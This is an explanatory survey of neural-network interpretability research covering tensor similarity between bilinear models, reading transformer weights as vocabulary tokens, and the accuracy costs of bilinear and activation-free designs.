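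Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, the cosine similarity between the weight tensors of two multilinear models. It ranges from −1 to 1. The tensors have to be symmetrised before they are compared, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a neuron can compute x₁x₂ with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), or with the two vectors swapped. The unsymmetrised interaction matrices each have a single 1, in different places, so their cosine similarity is 0. After symmetrisation the matrices are identical, and the similarity is 1.

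A cosine similarity is an inner product divided by the sizes of the two tensors, and each size is itself the square root of a tensor's inner product with itself. The task is therefore to compute inner products without building the tensors. Suppose one network multiplies two quantities p and q from the layer below, and the other multiplies r and s. Then

⟨pq, rs⟩ = ½(⟨p, r⟩⟨q, s⟩ + ⟨p, s⟩⟨q, r⟩)

where ⟨p, r⟩ is the inner product of the tensors for p and r. The second term on the right comes from the symmetrisation, since pq and qp are the same product. An inner product at one layer therefore depends only on inner products at the layer below.

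The algorithm, called Gram recursion, keeps a table G of the inner products between every quantity in one network and every quantity in the other. It starts at the input with the identity matrix. If the networks' bilinear layers have weight matrices W, V, P and W′, V′, P′, the table for the next layer is

P[(WGW′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGV′ᵀ) + (WGV′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGW′ᵀ)]P′ᵀ

apart from a factor of ½, which cancels in the final division. The sum of the diagonal of the last table is the inner product of the two networks. Each layer requires only a few ordinary matrix multiplications, so the calculation is practical even when the polynomial is enormous.

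### What a score means

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity of two symmetrised tensors is 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. The proof combines the polarisation result described earlier with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the cosine of two vectors is 1 only if they point the same way. The multiple can matter in practice, because doubling scores of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged but raises that answer's softmax probability from 88% to 98%.

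The theorem requires symmetrising the whole tensor, which is possible for a single layer. For deeper networks this would destroy the tree structure, so the algorithm symmetrises each layer separately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain this restriction in an appendix and argue that the comparison is still principled for networks with the same tree structure. But it can miss a match. For example, one two-layer network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but the tensor for x₁x₂ has an inner product of zero with those for x₁² and x₂², so the recursion gives a similarity of 0. For deep networks, a score of 1 still proves that the functions match up to a positive factor, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ.

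There is also a connection between the weights and the models' behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that one can calculate from the weights how well two models' outputs agree on average when the inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a single output of a bilinear layer, with symmetric interaction matrices Q and Q′, the formula is

average of (xᵀQx)(xᵀQ′x) = 2 tr(QQ′) + tr(Q) tr(Q′)

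where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The first term is the inner product used so far, times two. The second raises the score when both outputs tend to have the same sign. For the functions x₁² and x₂², the plain similarity is 0, but the Gaussian version is ⅓ because both outputs are always positive.

The recursion above has no counterpart to the second term. In the x₁²x₂² example, it gives 0, while the exact Gaussian agreement is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call their algorithm "a very tight approximation" in their online summary, which may still be true for the networks they trained.

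They also tested how well tensor similarity predicts agreement on other kinds of input, because real inputs are rarely Gaussian. They trained single bilinear layers to find the second-largest of four numbers drawn from nine distributions. For eight of the nine, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the agreement between the models' outputs. The exception, at 0.61, was a distribution in which the last number was always −10. The models learned never to choose that number, so many of their weights had no effect on the answer but still counted towards the similarity score.

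A commenter on the online summary raised a similar objection, that for language models, differences on random strings of text could dominate the score. The reply was that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that the measure can be adapted to a particular dataset if necessary. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour would want to include strange inputs, but someone studying how a model handles English would not. Adapting the measure to a dataset also makes it less independent of data.

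### Following a network through training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the score mainly to compare a network with earlier versions of itself. In one experiment, they studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning something else. They trained a single-layer bilinear network on the SVHN digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. After a control stage with all ten digits, they removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back.

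The parts of the tensor that belong to each output can be compared separately. For the output "9", the versions trained before any 9s appeared were similar to the version trained after the 9s were removed, and almost unrelated to all the versions trained with 9s. The other outputs changed much less. Comparing the weight matrices directly, or comparing outputs with a standard measure called CKA, showed the pattern only weakly.

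Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also took a second network, trained from a different random starting point, and subtracted the tensor it had before learning the 9s from the one it had afterwards. The difference represents what that network gained by learning to recognise 9s. The similarity between this difference and the first network rose and fell as the first network learned, forgot and relearned the digit. Comparing matrices would be very unlikely to show this, because the two networks arrange their neurons differently.

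Another experiment used modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, in which they memorise the training examples early and become able to solve new ones much later. Earlier research had shown that the general solution represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies. The similarity scores separated the untrained, memorising and final stages of a single-layer network. They also showed that the network kept reorganising after it had reached perfect accuracy on new examples. This was confirmed by the frequencies in its weights, which settled only near the end of training.

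These networks had only one layer, as did the one in which the researchers planted a backdoor. The only deep model was a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Its polynomial has degree 25. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and compared 101 versions saved during training. Tensor similarity separated these versions into stages with sharp transitions, while the other measures mostly distinguished only the earliest versions from the rest.

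One of those other measures compared the models' outputs on random Gaussian inputs. If tensor similarity were exactly the average agreement on such inputs, the two measures should have shown the same stages. The mismatch may come from the approximation for deep networks, or from sampling, because rare large inputs strongly affect a degree-25 polynomial and a limited sample can easily miss them. It is unclear what the stages represent, and the researchers did not investigate what the model was learning at each transition.

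### Normalisation

All of these calculations require the network to be a polynomial. Normalisation usually prevents this because it divides a vector by its own size, which depends on the input and takes a square root to compute. The experiments handle normalisation in different ways.

| Model | Normalisation | Is the network a polynomial? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer χ-net | Division by an average size, fixed after training | Yes |
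| Single-layer SVHN network | None | Yes |
| Two-layer transformer | Division of the whole text by one number | Yes, up to a positive factor set by the first token |
| Riggs's 500-million-parameter transformers | Separate division at each position, and of queries and keys | No |

The χ-net has the cleanest solution. During training, each layer divides its values by an average size, which then stays the same for every input. This constant can be multiplied into the neighbouring weight matrix, so nothing remains outside the tensor. However, it can't adapt to an input with unusually large values.

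The two-layer transformer divides the whole sequence by one number just before the unembedding. This number is the size of the residual stream at the first position. That position can attend only to itself, so the number depends only on the first token. The division can therefore change the model's confidence but can't change which token it predicts. The paper also lists normalisation layers in the modular-addition network, without explaining how the similarity calculation handles them.

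Larger models generally need more normalisation to train well. Riggs's models use RMSNorm, the standard method of dividing the vector at each position by its own size. In the discussion of *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, he writes that RMSNorm can also be treated as a tensor network, and refers to an explanation that was still unpublished. For bilinear MLP layers, a short calculation suggests how this could work. Let r be the size of the vector x, so that r² is the average of its squared entries. A bilinear layer B without biases gives B(x/r) = B(x)/r², and after adding the result to the residual stream we have

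x + B(x)/r² = (r²x + B(x))/r²

The numerator is a polynomial, and the next normalisation removes the positive factor 1/r². A stack of these layers is therefore a polynomial up to a positive factor, but each layer multiplies the degree by 3 instead of 2.

The same trick doesn't work for bilinear attention. The earlier token's vector enters each term three times, which leaves a factor of r³ and therefore a square root. Each earlier token also has its own r, so the factors don't cancel. Riggs's normalisation of queries and keys causes a similar problem. Applying ODT or tensor similarity to models like his would require either a different kind of normalisation or an approximation whose error would have to be measured.

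### From a score to an explanation

Tensor similarity can show that a network has changed and which outputs the change affects, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write in their online summary that "we still don't know what the difference is". This hardly mattered in the forgetting experiment, because they had caused the change themselves and so knew what it was. They had no such knowledge for the stages of the two-layer transformer.

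ODT comes closer to an explanation because it produces directions that people can look at. But according to a reply in the discussion of the same summary, the algorithm leaves many connections between these directions even though it reduces their number in each layer, so it is hard to describe a later feature in terms of earlier ones. The first two layers of the digit network were an exception, with few strong connections apart from those to the constant. The third layer, where most of the multiplication happens, was denser.

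Rotating the directions could also reduce the number of connections, but ODT's directions must be at right angles, which limits how much this can help. The reply suggests a decomposition that groups all the components writing to the same output, without requiring them to be simple on the input side. Nobody has yet shown that this decomposition gives readable features in a deep network.

Dooms and colleagues also expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret, because they may contain complicated interactions across several layers. According to their project page, CompInterp, they are extending the methods to convolutional networks and transformers. So far, the pictures of digits are the only features from these whole-network decompositions that anyone has described in words, and they depend on two nearly linear layers. For language, there is no multilayer counterpart to the negation circuit.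 If deep language models rely on as many small heuristics as Greenblatt found, even an exact and efficient decomposition may have no short description.

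## What can be read from an ordinary transformer's weights in vocabulary space?

Bilinear layers and bilinear attention are rare, and most language models in use are ordinary transformers. Researchers can still read some of these transformers' weights by translating them into tokens, without training anything or running the model on text.

### Why weights translate into tokens

Suppose a layer adds a vector w to the residual stream, and no later layer changes it or reacts to it before it reaches the unembedding matrix W_U. Leaving normalisation aside, w raises a token's score by u·w, where u is that token's unembedding vector. The product W_U w gives this amount for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. The tokens with the largest values are the ones w promotes most.

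Weights that read from the stream can be translated into vocabulary space in a similar way. A neuron with input weights k responds to k·x, so k·e measures how strongly a token with embedding e would activate the neuron by itself. The product W_Eᵀk gives this number for every token.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but many other models learn two separate ones. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) found that in two such models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, the correlation between the two matrices fell during roughly the last 85% of training. Reading these models' weights in vocabulary space therefore requires the embedding for weights that read from the residual stream and the unembedding for weights that write to it.

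The lists are often easy to understand because related words have similar vectors. When Papadimitriou and Prince compared distances between embeddings with human ratings of word similarity, the agreement was close to its final level within 10,000 training steps. This similarity between vectors also makes a tidy list weaker evidence than it seems, because a vector that points towards "kg" will probably point towards "cm" as well, whatever the layer uses it for.

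### A translation for each kind of weight

If neuron a has input weights kₐ and output weights vₐ, an MLP layer computes

output = Σₐ σ(kₐ·x) vₐ

where σ is the nonlinear function. Researchers in this field call kₐ the neuron's key and vₐ its value. In 2022, Geva and colleagues showed that many values make sense as lists of tokens. The input determines how much of vₐ the layer adds, but the direction of vₐ is fixed.

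*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the translation to the MLP keys and all the attention matrices. It built on Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention-only models, which treats each head as two token-by-token tables.

| Weights | Translation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP value v | W_U v | Tokens the neuron promotes |
| MLP key k | W_Eᵀk | Tokens that activate the neuron |
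| Output-value matrix W_OV | W_U W_OV W_E | How much attending to one token raises the score of another |
| Query-key matrix M | W_EᵀMW_E | How strongly one token attends to another, before the softmax |
| One term σuvᵀ of a matrix's singular value decomposition | W_Eᵀv and W_U u | Tokens the term reads and tokens it writes |

Dar and colleagues start from an exact identity. Let t = W_U x be the stream's current state expressed as token scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the residual stream, so this step normally loses nothing, and some matrix B recovers x as Bt. The input to a neuron is then

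k·x = k·(Bt) = (Bᵀk)·t

and Bᵀk is an exact description of the key in vocabulary space. However, it is exact only with all 50,000 entries, and people read only the top of the list. Dar and colleagues found that the largest entries of this version represent the vector poorly, so they replaced B with W_Uᵀ, which gives W_U k. This is the same as W_Eᵀk in GPT-2. The lists that people read are therefore approximations, chosen because their top entries are more informative.

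### A head that copies

Take a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and three tokens, with "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "rain" at (0, 1). It uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. If a head's output-value matrix doubles every vector, the entries of W_U W_OV W_E are twice the dot products of the token vectors:

| Token attended to | Effect on "cat" | Effect on "dog" | Effect on "rain" |
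|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| dog | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| rain | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

The largest entry in every row is on the diagonal, so the head promotes whichever token it attends to. It also promotes "dog" when it attends to "cat", because their vectors overlap. If the head gives half its attention to "cat", that token's contribution is half the first row. The table doesn't show how much attention the head gives each token, since that depends on the query-key matrix and the softmax.

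Reversing the sign of W_OV gives a head that suppresses the tokens it attends to. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates and doubles them would turn "cat" into "rain", and a head could map a country to its capital in the same way.

The eigenvalues of W_OV also help distinguish these cases. The copying head has two eigenvalues of 2, the suppressing head has two of −2, and the swapping head has one of each. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a one-layer model with two heads, whose task is to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. The paper uses the eigenvalues to identify one head as a copying head, which amplifies what it attends to without rotating or reversing it.

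### Neurons, film reviews and matching layers

Dar and colleagues tried the translation mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads. They listed the 50 largest entries of each table for a few heads. Some heads connected parts of words, and others specialised in gender, geography or a part of speech. For the MLP layers, they looked for neurons whose key and value shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. Examples drawn at random from this group dealt with topics such as months, media and organs of the body. Because the heads were chosen by hand and only about 5% of neurons met the 15% threshold, these examples show that some weights are readable but not that most are.

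To see what fine-tuning changes, they also trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, and translated the differences into tokens. Many of the resulting lists contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", so a reader could have guessed the subject of the training without seeing the data. The words appeared in the MLP keys and the query, key and value matrices. Surprisingly, they did not appear in the MLP values or attention output matrices, although the argument for translating weights into tokens is most direct for these, since they write to the residual stream.

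In another test, which did not depend on anyone's judgement of a list, Dar and colleagues compared 110-million-parameter BERT models trained from different random starting points. Such models use different internal coordinates, so comparing their raw weights is meaningless. But if they share a vocabulary, their weights can be translated into tokens and then compared. The researchers calculated the average correlation between the translated weights of every pair of layers, then used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching. Layers tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the translation, the matching looked random.

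This is good evidence that the translation preserves something real about each layer, but it doesn't show that the top tokens explain what the layer does. In a more demanding test, Dar and colleagues used the shared vocabulary to convert the internal states of GPT-2 medium into the coordinates of the smaller GPT-2, then fed them to the three layers trained on film reviews. Three of 11 attempts classified about 70% of reviews correctly, and the others did not do significantly better than chance (50%).

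### Predicting what attention heads do

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested the output-value tables much more thoroughly. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and studied six models with up to 70 billion parameters. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word ranks high in the first word's row, usually in the top 10, or in the top 25 for the Llama models because their vocabularies are larger. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, which means at least seven correct capitals for the 43 country-capital pairs in GPT-2's vocabulary.

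That threshold is low, and similar embeddings might have been enough to meet it. To check, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. In five models, no random matrix met the threshold for any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, five random matrices met it, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

They then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", checked whether each head's output promoted the expected word, and correlated this result with the score from the weights across heads. In a separate test, they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 in most models, and measured how well the model could still answer questions that required that relation. The table gives some of the results for Pythia 12B.

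| Relation | Correlation, head attends only to the word | Correlation, normal attention | Accuracy before removal | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Object to category | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Word to first letter | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
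| Copying | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The correlations are high, but they test only part of the reading. Elhelo and Geva translated the heads' outputs with the same unembedding matrix, so the comparison doesn't show whether later layers use those outputs as the translation suggests. Removing the heads addresses this, and in Pythia 12B it reduced performance on every relation tested far more than removing random heads did. Performance on unrelated tasks also fell, by up to a third, so some of the heads contribute to other tasks. In the Llama models the effect was often smaller, but for nine of 11 relations it exceeded both the effect of removing random heads and the effect on unrelated tasks.

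Some readings predicted behaviour poorly. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between reading and behaviour was about 0.45 for mapping a profession to its workplace. For mapping a word to its last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. Elhelo and Geva take such drops as a sign that a head may behave differently in different contexts, which a fixed table cannot show.

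The main advantage of the tables over studying the model on a particular task is that they can reveal heads the task doesn't use. Earlier researchers had found heads in GPT-2 small that copy or suppress names when the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The tables showed all of these heads and 25 others that do something similar. Those 25 may play no part in that task, but they could matter in one that nobody has tested.

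Because a list of relations can miss any that aren't on it, Elhelo and Geva also tried to describe heads without choosing a relation first. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head's matrix lengthened most. They then listed the five tokens that each of these promoted most and asked GPT-4o to look for a pattern. It found one in 62% of heads. For example, one head turned units of time into longer ones, such as "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern.

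### Directions instead of neurons

Individual neurons are often polysemantic, so the list of tokens for one neuron can mix several themes. A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which a whole matrix has the largest effect. In 2022, Millidge and Black translated these directions into tokens for attention heads and MLP layers, and many of the lists had a clear theme. Elhelo and Geva object that a list of tokens for one direction doesn't show which inputs the matrix maps to which outputs. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, pairs each direction that an MLP matrix detects with the one that it writes, and measures how much each pair contributes directly to GPT-2's predictions.

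The method also works on models that process images. *From Weights to Concepts* applies it to the output-value matrices of CLIP, an image-and-text model, and edits the model by changing individual singular values.

Singular vectors have the same weaknesses as the eigenvectors of bilinear layers, including unstable directions when two singular values are nearly equal. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids this instability by reading the whole space that a head writes to. It projects every token's unembedding vector onto that space and finds the tokens that fit it best. Unlike individual singular vectors, however, the result doesn't separate the head's different functions.

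*Beyond Components* (2025) reports that an attention head previously known only for copying names contains several overlapping functions, each along its own singular directions. The method finds the important directions by training a mask to reproduce the model's behaviour on chosen tasks, so it needs data as well as weights. Some directions remained hard to interpret.

### How depth affects the translation

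The translation assumes that later layers do not change a vector. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how well this assumption holds in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They split each weight matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately. For each direction that writes to the residual stream, they used the unembedding to predict which tokens it would promote and which it would suppress. They then added the direction to the stream while the model processed a few short texts, and measured the actual changes. They compared the predicted and actual changes by rank correlation, where 1 means that the prediction put all the tokens in the right order.

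| Layer, counted from 0 | Correlation for MLP outputs | Correlation for attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For MLP layers near the input, the translation into vocabulary space predicts almost nothing about the model's output. It is accurate only in the last layer, after which little can change the output. The correlations do not rise steadily between these layers, and many are modest even in the upper half of the model.

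Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices they tested passed their criteria, but one criterion was lenient. It required a correlation of only 0.05, and they did not apply it to the first six layers. The study also covers only one model, so the correlations may differ in others.

Elhelo and Geva saw a similar pattern in attention heads. Using GPT-4o to look for themes, they found one in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers. They suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features that later layers use and that don't correspond to output tokens.

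The input side has a related problem, because heads above the first layer don't receive plain token embeddings. In every model except the largest, Elhelo and Geva first passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer. This still requires no text, since it only has to be done once for each token, but it ignores what the other layers and the surrounding words contribute.

### What the lists leave out

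Even when a neuron's key and value are both readable, they may not show when the neuron is active, because the translation skips the nonlinear function between them. The gated layers in many newer models are also harder to read because a value vector's coefficient is a product of two numbers and can be negative, so the same neuron can promote its listed tokens on one input and suppress them on another. In Gemma, one of these layers' two input matrices passed Manvi and Tajreen's tests only after they multiplied it by average gate values measured on text.

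Normalisation is easier to handle approximately. Dar and colleagues leave it out, as Elhage and colleagues did, because it changes a vector's size but not its direction. If one folds its fixed scaling factors into the neighbouring weights, it affects the strength of a listed effect but not the order of the tokens. (Researchers have also removed normalisation from trained models.)

Researchers have made less progress on where heads attend. Elhelo and Geva analyse only the output-value matrices and leave the query-key matrices to future work. Query-key tables are easier to use in the first layer, where the inputs are still close to plain embeddings. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* describes a 2025 study that used GPT-2 small's first-layer tables to explain, without running the model, how it joins pieces of words together.

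Many operations have no token to represent them. Elhelo and Geva give idioms and information about position as examples. Weights that show no theme may therefore still do something important that single tokens can't express.

Even when a theme exists, the result depends on which entries of the table one reads. One can read the largest entries, but these may all belong to a few tokens with large embeddings. Elhelo and Geva instead started with the tokens that the head's matrix lengthened most. In GPT-2 xl, the entries selected by the two methods overlapped by only about 1% on average. Two readers using different methods could therefore describe the same head differently without either making a mistake.

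### Models built to be read as tokens

One way to make the translation more reliable is to design the model around it. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues did this in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). A Backpack model gives each token several sense vectors, 16 in their main model, which are the same in every text. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, each multiplied by a weight:

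scores = W_U Σⱼ Σₛ αⱼₛ cₛ(xⱼ)

Here cₛ(xⱼ) is sense s of the token at position j, and αⱼₛ is its weight. No later layer can alter a sense vector, so W_U cₛ(xⱼ) gives its exact effect on the scores before scaling by αⱼₛ. These weights are never negative, so a sense that promotes a word in one text cannot suppress it in another.

This also makes the model easier to edit. Hewitt and colleagues traced a source of gender bias to one sense vector and reduced the bias by suppressing that sense everywhere. Their model needed 170 million parameters to match the prediction error of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights α from the whole context, and its parameters are no easier to read, so the sense vectors show what each word can contribute but not when it will.

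Weight-sparse transformers are trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a language model could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, but almost none in ordinary models. It had more success with weights whose removal had a large effect. The explanations describe when a weight is active, not which tokens it promotes. The models tested so far are small.

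Shallow bilinear models combine token lists with an exact description of the MLP layer. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a one-layer language model along unembedding directions. The embedding matrix can translate the resulting eigenvectors into tokens, so both input and output are in vocabulary space. An ordinary neuron's two token lists leave out the nonlinear function between them, whereas a bilinear layer's interaction matrix gives the exact effect of every pair of input tokens on the chosen output token. In deeper bilinear models, SAE features replace the unembedding vectors as output directions, so the outputs no longer correspond to single tokens.

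## How much performance do readable designs give up?

Researchers usually compare language models by their loss, the average prediction error per token on text outside the training set. Small differences in loss are easier to judge when converted to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A loss that is 0.01 higher means a perplexity about 1% higher. Researchers can also express a gap as the extra training data or computing time the weaker design needs to reach the same loss.

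### Bilinear MLP layers

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) has the earliest evidence on transformer language models. It compared several kinds of MLP layer in models trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. The bilinear layer did better than ordinary layers with a ReLU or GELU nonlinearity and better than the original GLU, which has a sigmoid gate. It did slightly worse than SwiGLU, whose gate is a smooth function called Swish. Many current language models use SwiGLU, so readable layers should be compared with it.

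Pearce and colleagues compared three versions of a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories. With the same amount of data, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, a version with a ReLU gate reached 1.332, and the SwiGLU version reached 1.321. The bilinear version's perplexity was therefore about 1.6% higher than the SwiGLU version's. The SwiGLU version matched the bilinear version's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data.

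With the same training time, the difference almost vanished, at 1.337 against 1.336, because each training step took longer with SwiGLU and that model therefore trained on less text. The slowdown probably reflects the software more than the design. For each token, an MLP layer of this size does about 3.1 million multiplications in its three matrices but evaluates the gate function only 2,048 times, which should add very little work. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient program could change the result. The 6% is therefore the safer figure, although it comes from very simple text. They say the result held at every size they tried, but they give numbers only for this one. Their larger models, trained on web text, have no SwiGLU counterpart.

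Comparisons with ungated layers should account for parameter count, because a bilinear layer has three weight matrices and an ordinary MLP layer has two. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues note that replacing an ordinary MLP layer with a bilinear layer of the same width gives the model 33% more parameters. To compensate, they made the hidden layer three times as wide as the residual stream instead of four times. The bilinear model still has about 8% more parameters, not counting the embeddings.

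On handwritten digits, a bilinear network trained with both noise and weight decay to make its weights easier to read was as accurate as one trained with neither. The noise, described earlier, slightly raised accuracy, while weight decay, which cleaned up the pictures further, lowered it.

### Image networks without activation functions

The χ-nets described earlier replace every hidden nonlinearity with multiplication. In their abstract, Dooms and colleagues say that these networks keep "equal accuracy" compared with ordinary ones. Their own measurements on photographs of house numbers show a small but consistent gap:

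| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Difference in percentage points | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The three-layer χ-net makes about 15% more mistakes than the three-layer ReLU network and is slightly less accurate than a single-layer ReLU network. The four-layer χ-net only matches a two-layer ReLU network. The paper's appendix describes the result as "near-accuracy parity", which is fairer than the description in the abstract.

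More training on the same data may not close this gap. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks benefited from further passes through the same images, while χ-nets sometimes did not. A design that needs 6% more data can be given it when new data are plentiful, but the deficit may be permanent if the dataset is fixed.

For larger image networks, Dooms and colleagues cite *Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024), which reports that image classifiers without activation functions can perform on par with modern designs. This is encouraging about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a person could understand the weights, even with something like ODT.

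### Bilinear attention at 500 million parameters

Replacing the softmax is the larger change, and the main evidence on how much it hurts performance comes from one set of experiments. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of MLP layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He measured how much training each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention needed slightly more training, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one.

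This figure is uncertain. The extra query and key matrices gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters, so part of their performance may come from size. Riggs tried to allow for this by training a model with differential attention, a published design that also computes two patterns per head. Differential attention reportedly needs about a third less data or a third fewer parameters than standard attention, but in his runs it did about 100% worse. He suggests that the cause could be the model's size, the training settings or a bug. Because his set-up failed to reproduce the published gain, his results for the other variants may also be inaccurate.

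Bilinear attention was also much slower in practice, because softmax attention had a highly optimised program and bilinear attention did not. Riggs set this difference aside by assuming that both take the same time per step. Bilinear attention needs less computation on very long texts, but nobody has yet used this to make training faster.

At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear models did much worse than the standard one. Riggs attributes this to tuning rather than to the design improving with scale. He started from a code base whose settings other people had tuned, over many attempts, for softmax attention at exactly that size, which gave the standard model an advantage it lacked at 500 million parameters. If he is right, better settings could improve the results for bilinear attention at both sizes.

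Allowing for all this, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. That range includes both the 4% figure and no difference. His models also keep the normalisation of queries and keys. The exact methods would require removing it, and how much that would hurt performance is unknown.

### Recalling earlier text

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a specific weakness. Suppose a text gives a telephone number and repeats it two pages later. To predict the second mention, a model has to find the first and copy it. Few tokens depend on this kind of recall, so a model that is bad at it can still have a low loss.

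*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared models with different proportions of linear and softmax attention layers. Performance on ordinary language modelling hardly changed with the proportion. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, models with only linear attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, while a model with only softmax attention scored about 0.42.

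A newer design shows the same pattern. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) describes a form of linear attention whose memory grows slowly with the length of the text. At up to about 370 million parameters, it averaged 41.5% on six general language tasks, compared with 41.8% for a transformer of similar size. On retrieval tasks, it averaged 25.2%, which was below the transformer's 32.1% but more than three percentage points above the earlier log-linear design.

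Part of the deficit may come from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the number of items a linear model can recall depends on its memory size in much the same way across several designs. Even a single layer could learn to retrieve thousands of associations over long distances when the training task required it. With standard training on text, a softmax model learned to copy, but a comparable linear model did not do so reliably. Changes to the training narrowed the gap without more data or steps, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

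Most developers have found it easier to keep some softmax layers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, most designs came close to or exceeded the recall of a pure softmax model when they had one softmax layer for every three linear ones. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes two larger hybrid models, one with seven linear layers for every softmax layer and the other with four. It also reports curves fitted to the losses of models trained with different computing budgets, in which the hybrid consistently did better than pure softmax attention.

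The hybrid is a poor compromise for someone who wants to read the weights. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers in these models help determine what to look for, and the softmax layers look it up. The step that selects which earlier token the model uses therefore still contains a softmax. As explained earlier, the linear layers are often no easier to read.

Bilinear attention might avoid the worst of the recall problem. With a head size of 128, its running memory holds about 2.1 million numbers per head, compared with 16,384 for plain linear attention. If recall depends on memory size here too, bilinear attention should retain far more. But its flatter attention patterns could make exact recall harder. Riggs compared his models only by their loss, so his 4% figure is little evidence about either effect.

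### Which of these models people can read

The table lists the models trained from scratch. Its last column shows what each model's weights determine exactly, which is more than anyone has understood so far.

| Design | Where tested | Measured cost | What the weights describe exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLP (Shazeer) | Web text | Slightly worse than SwiGLU, better than ReLU | Each MLP layer |
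| Bilinear MLP (Pearce and colleagues) | 30 million parameters, children's stories | 6% more data than SwiGLU | Each MLP layer |
| χ-net (Dooms and colleagues) | One to four layers, house numbers | 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy | The whole network |
| Bilinear MLP and attention (Riggs) | 500 million parameters, web text | About 4% more data, recall not tested | Everything except normalisation |
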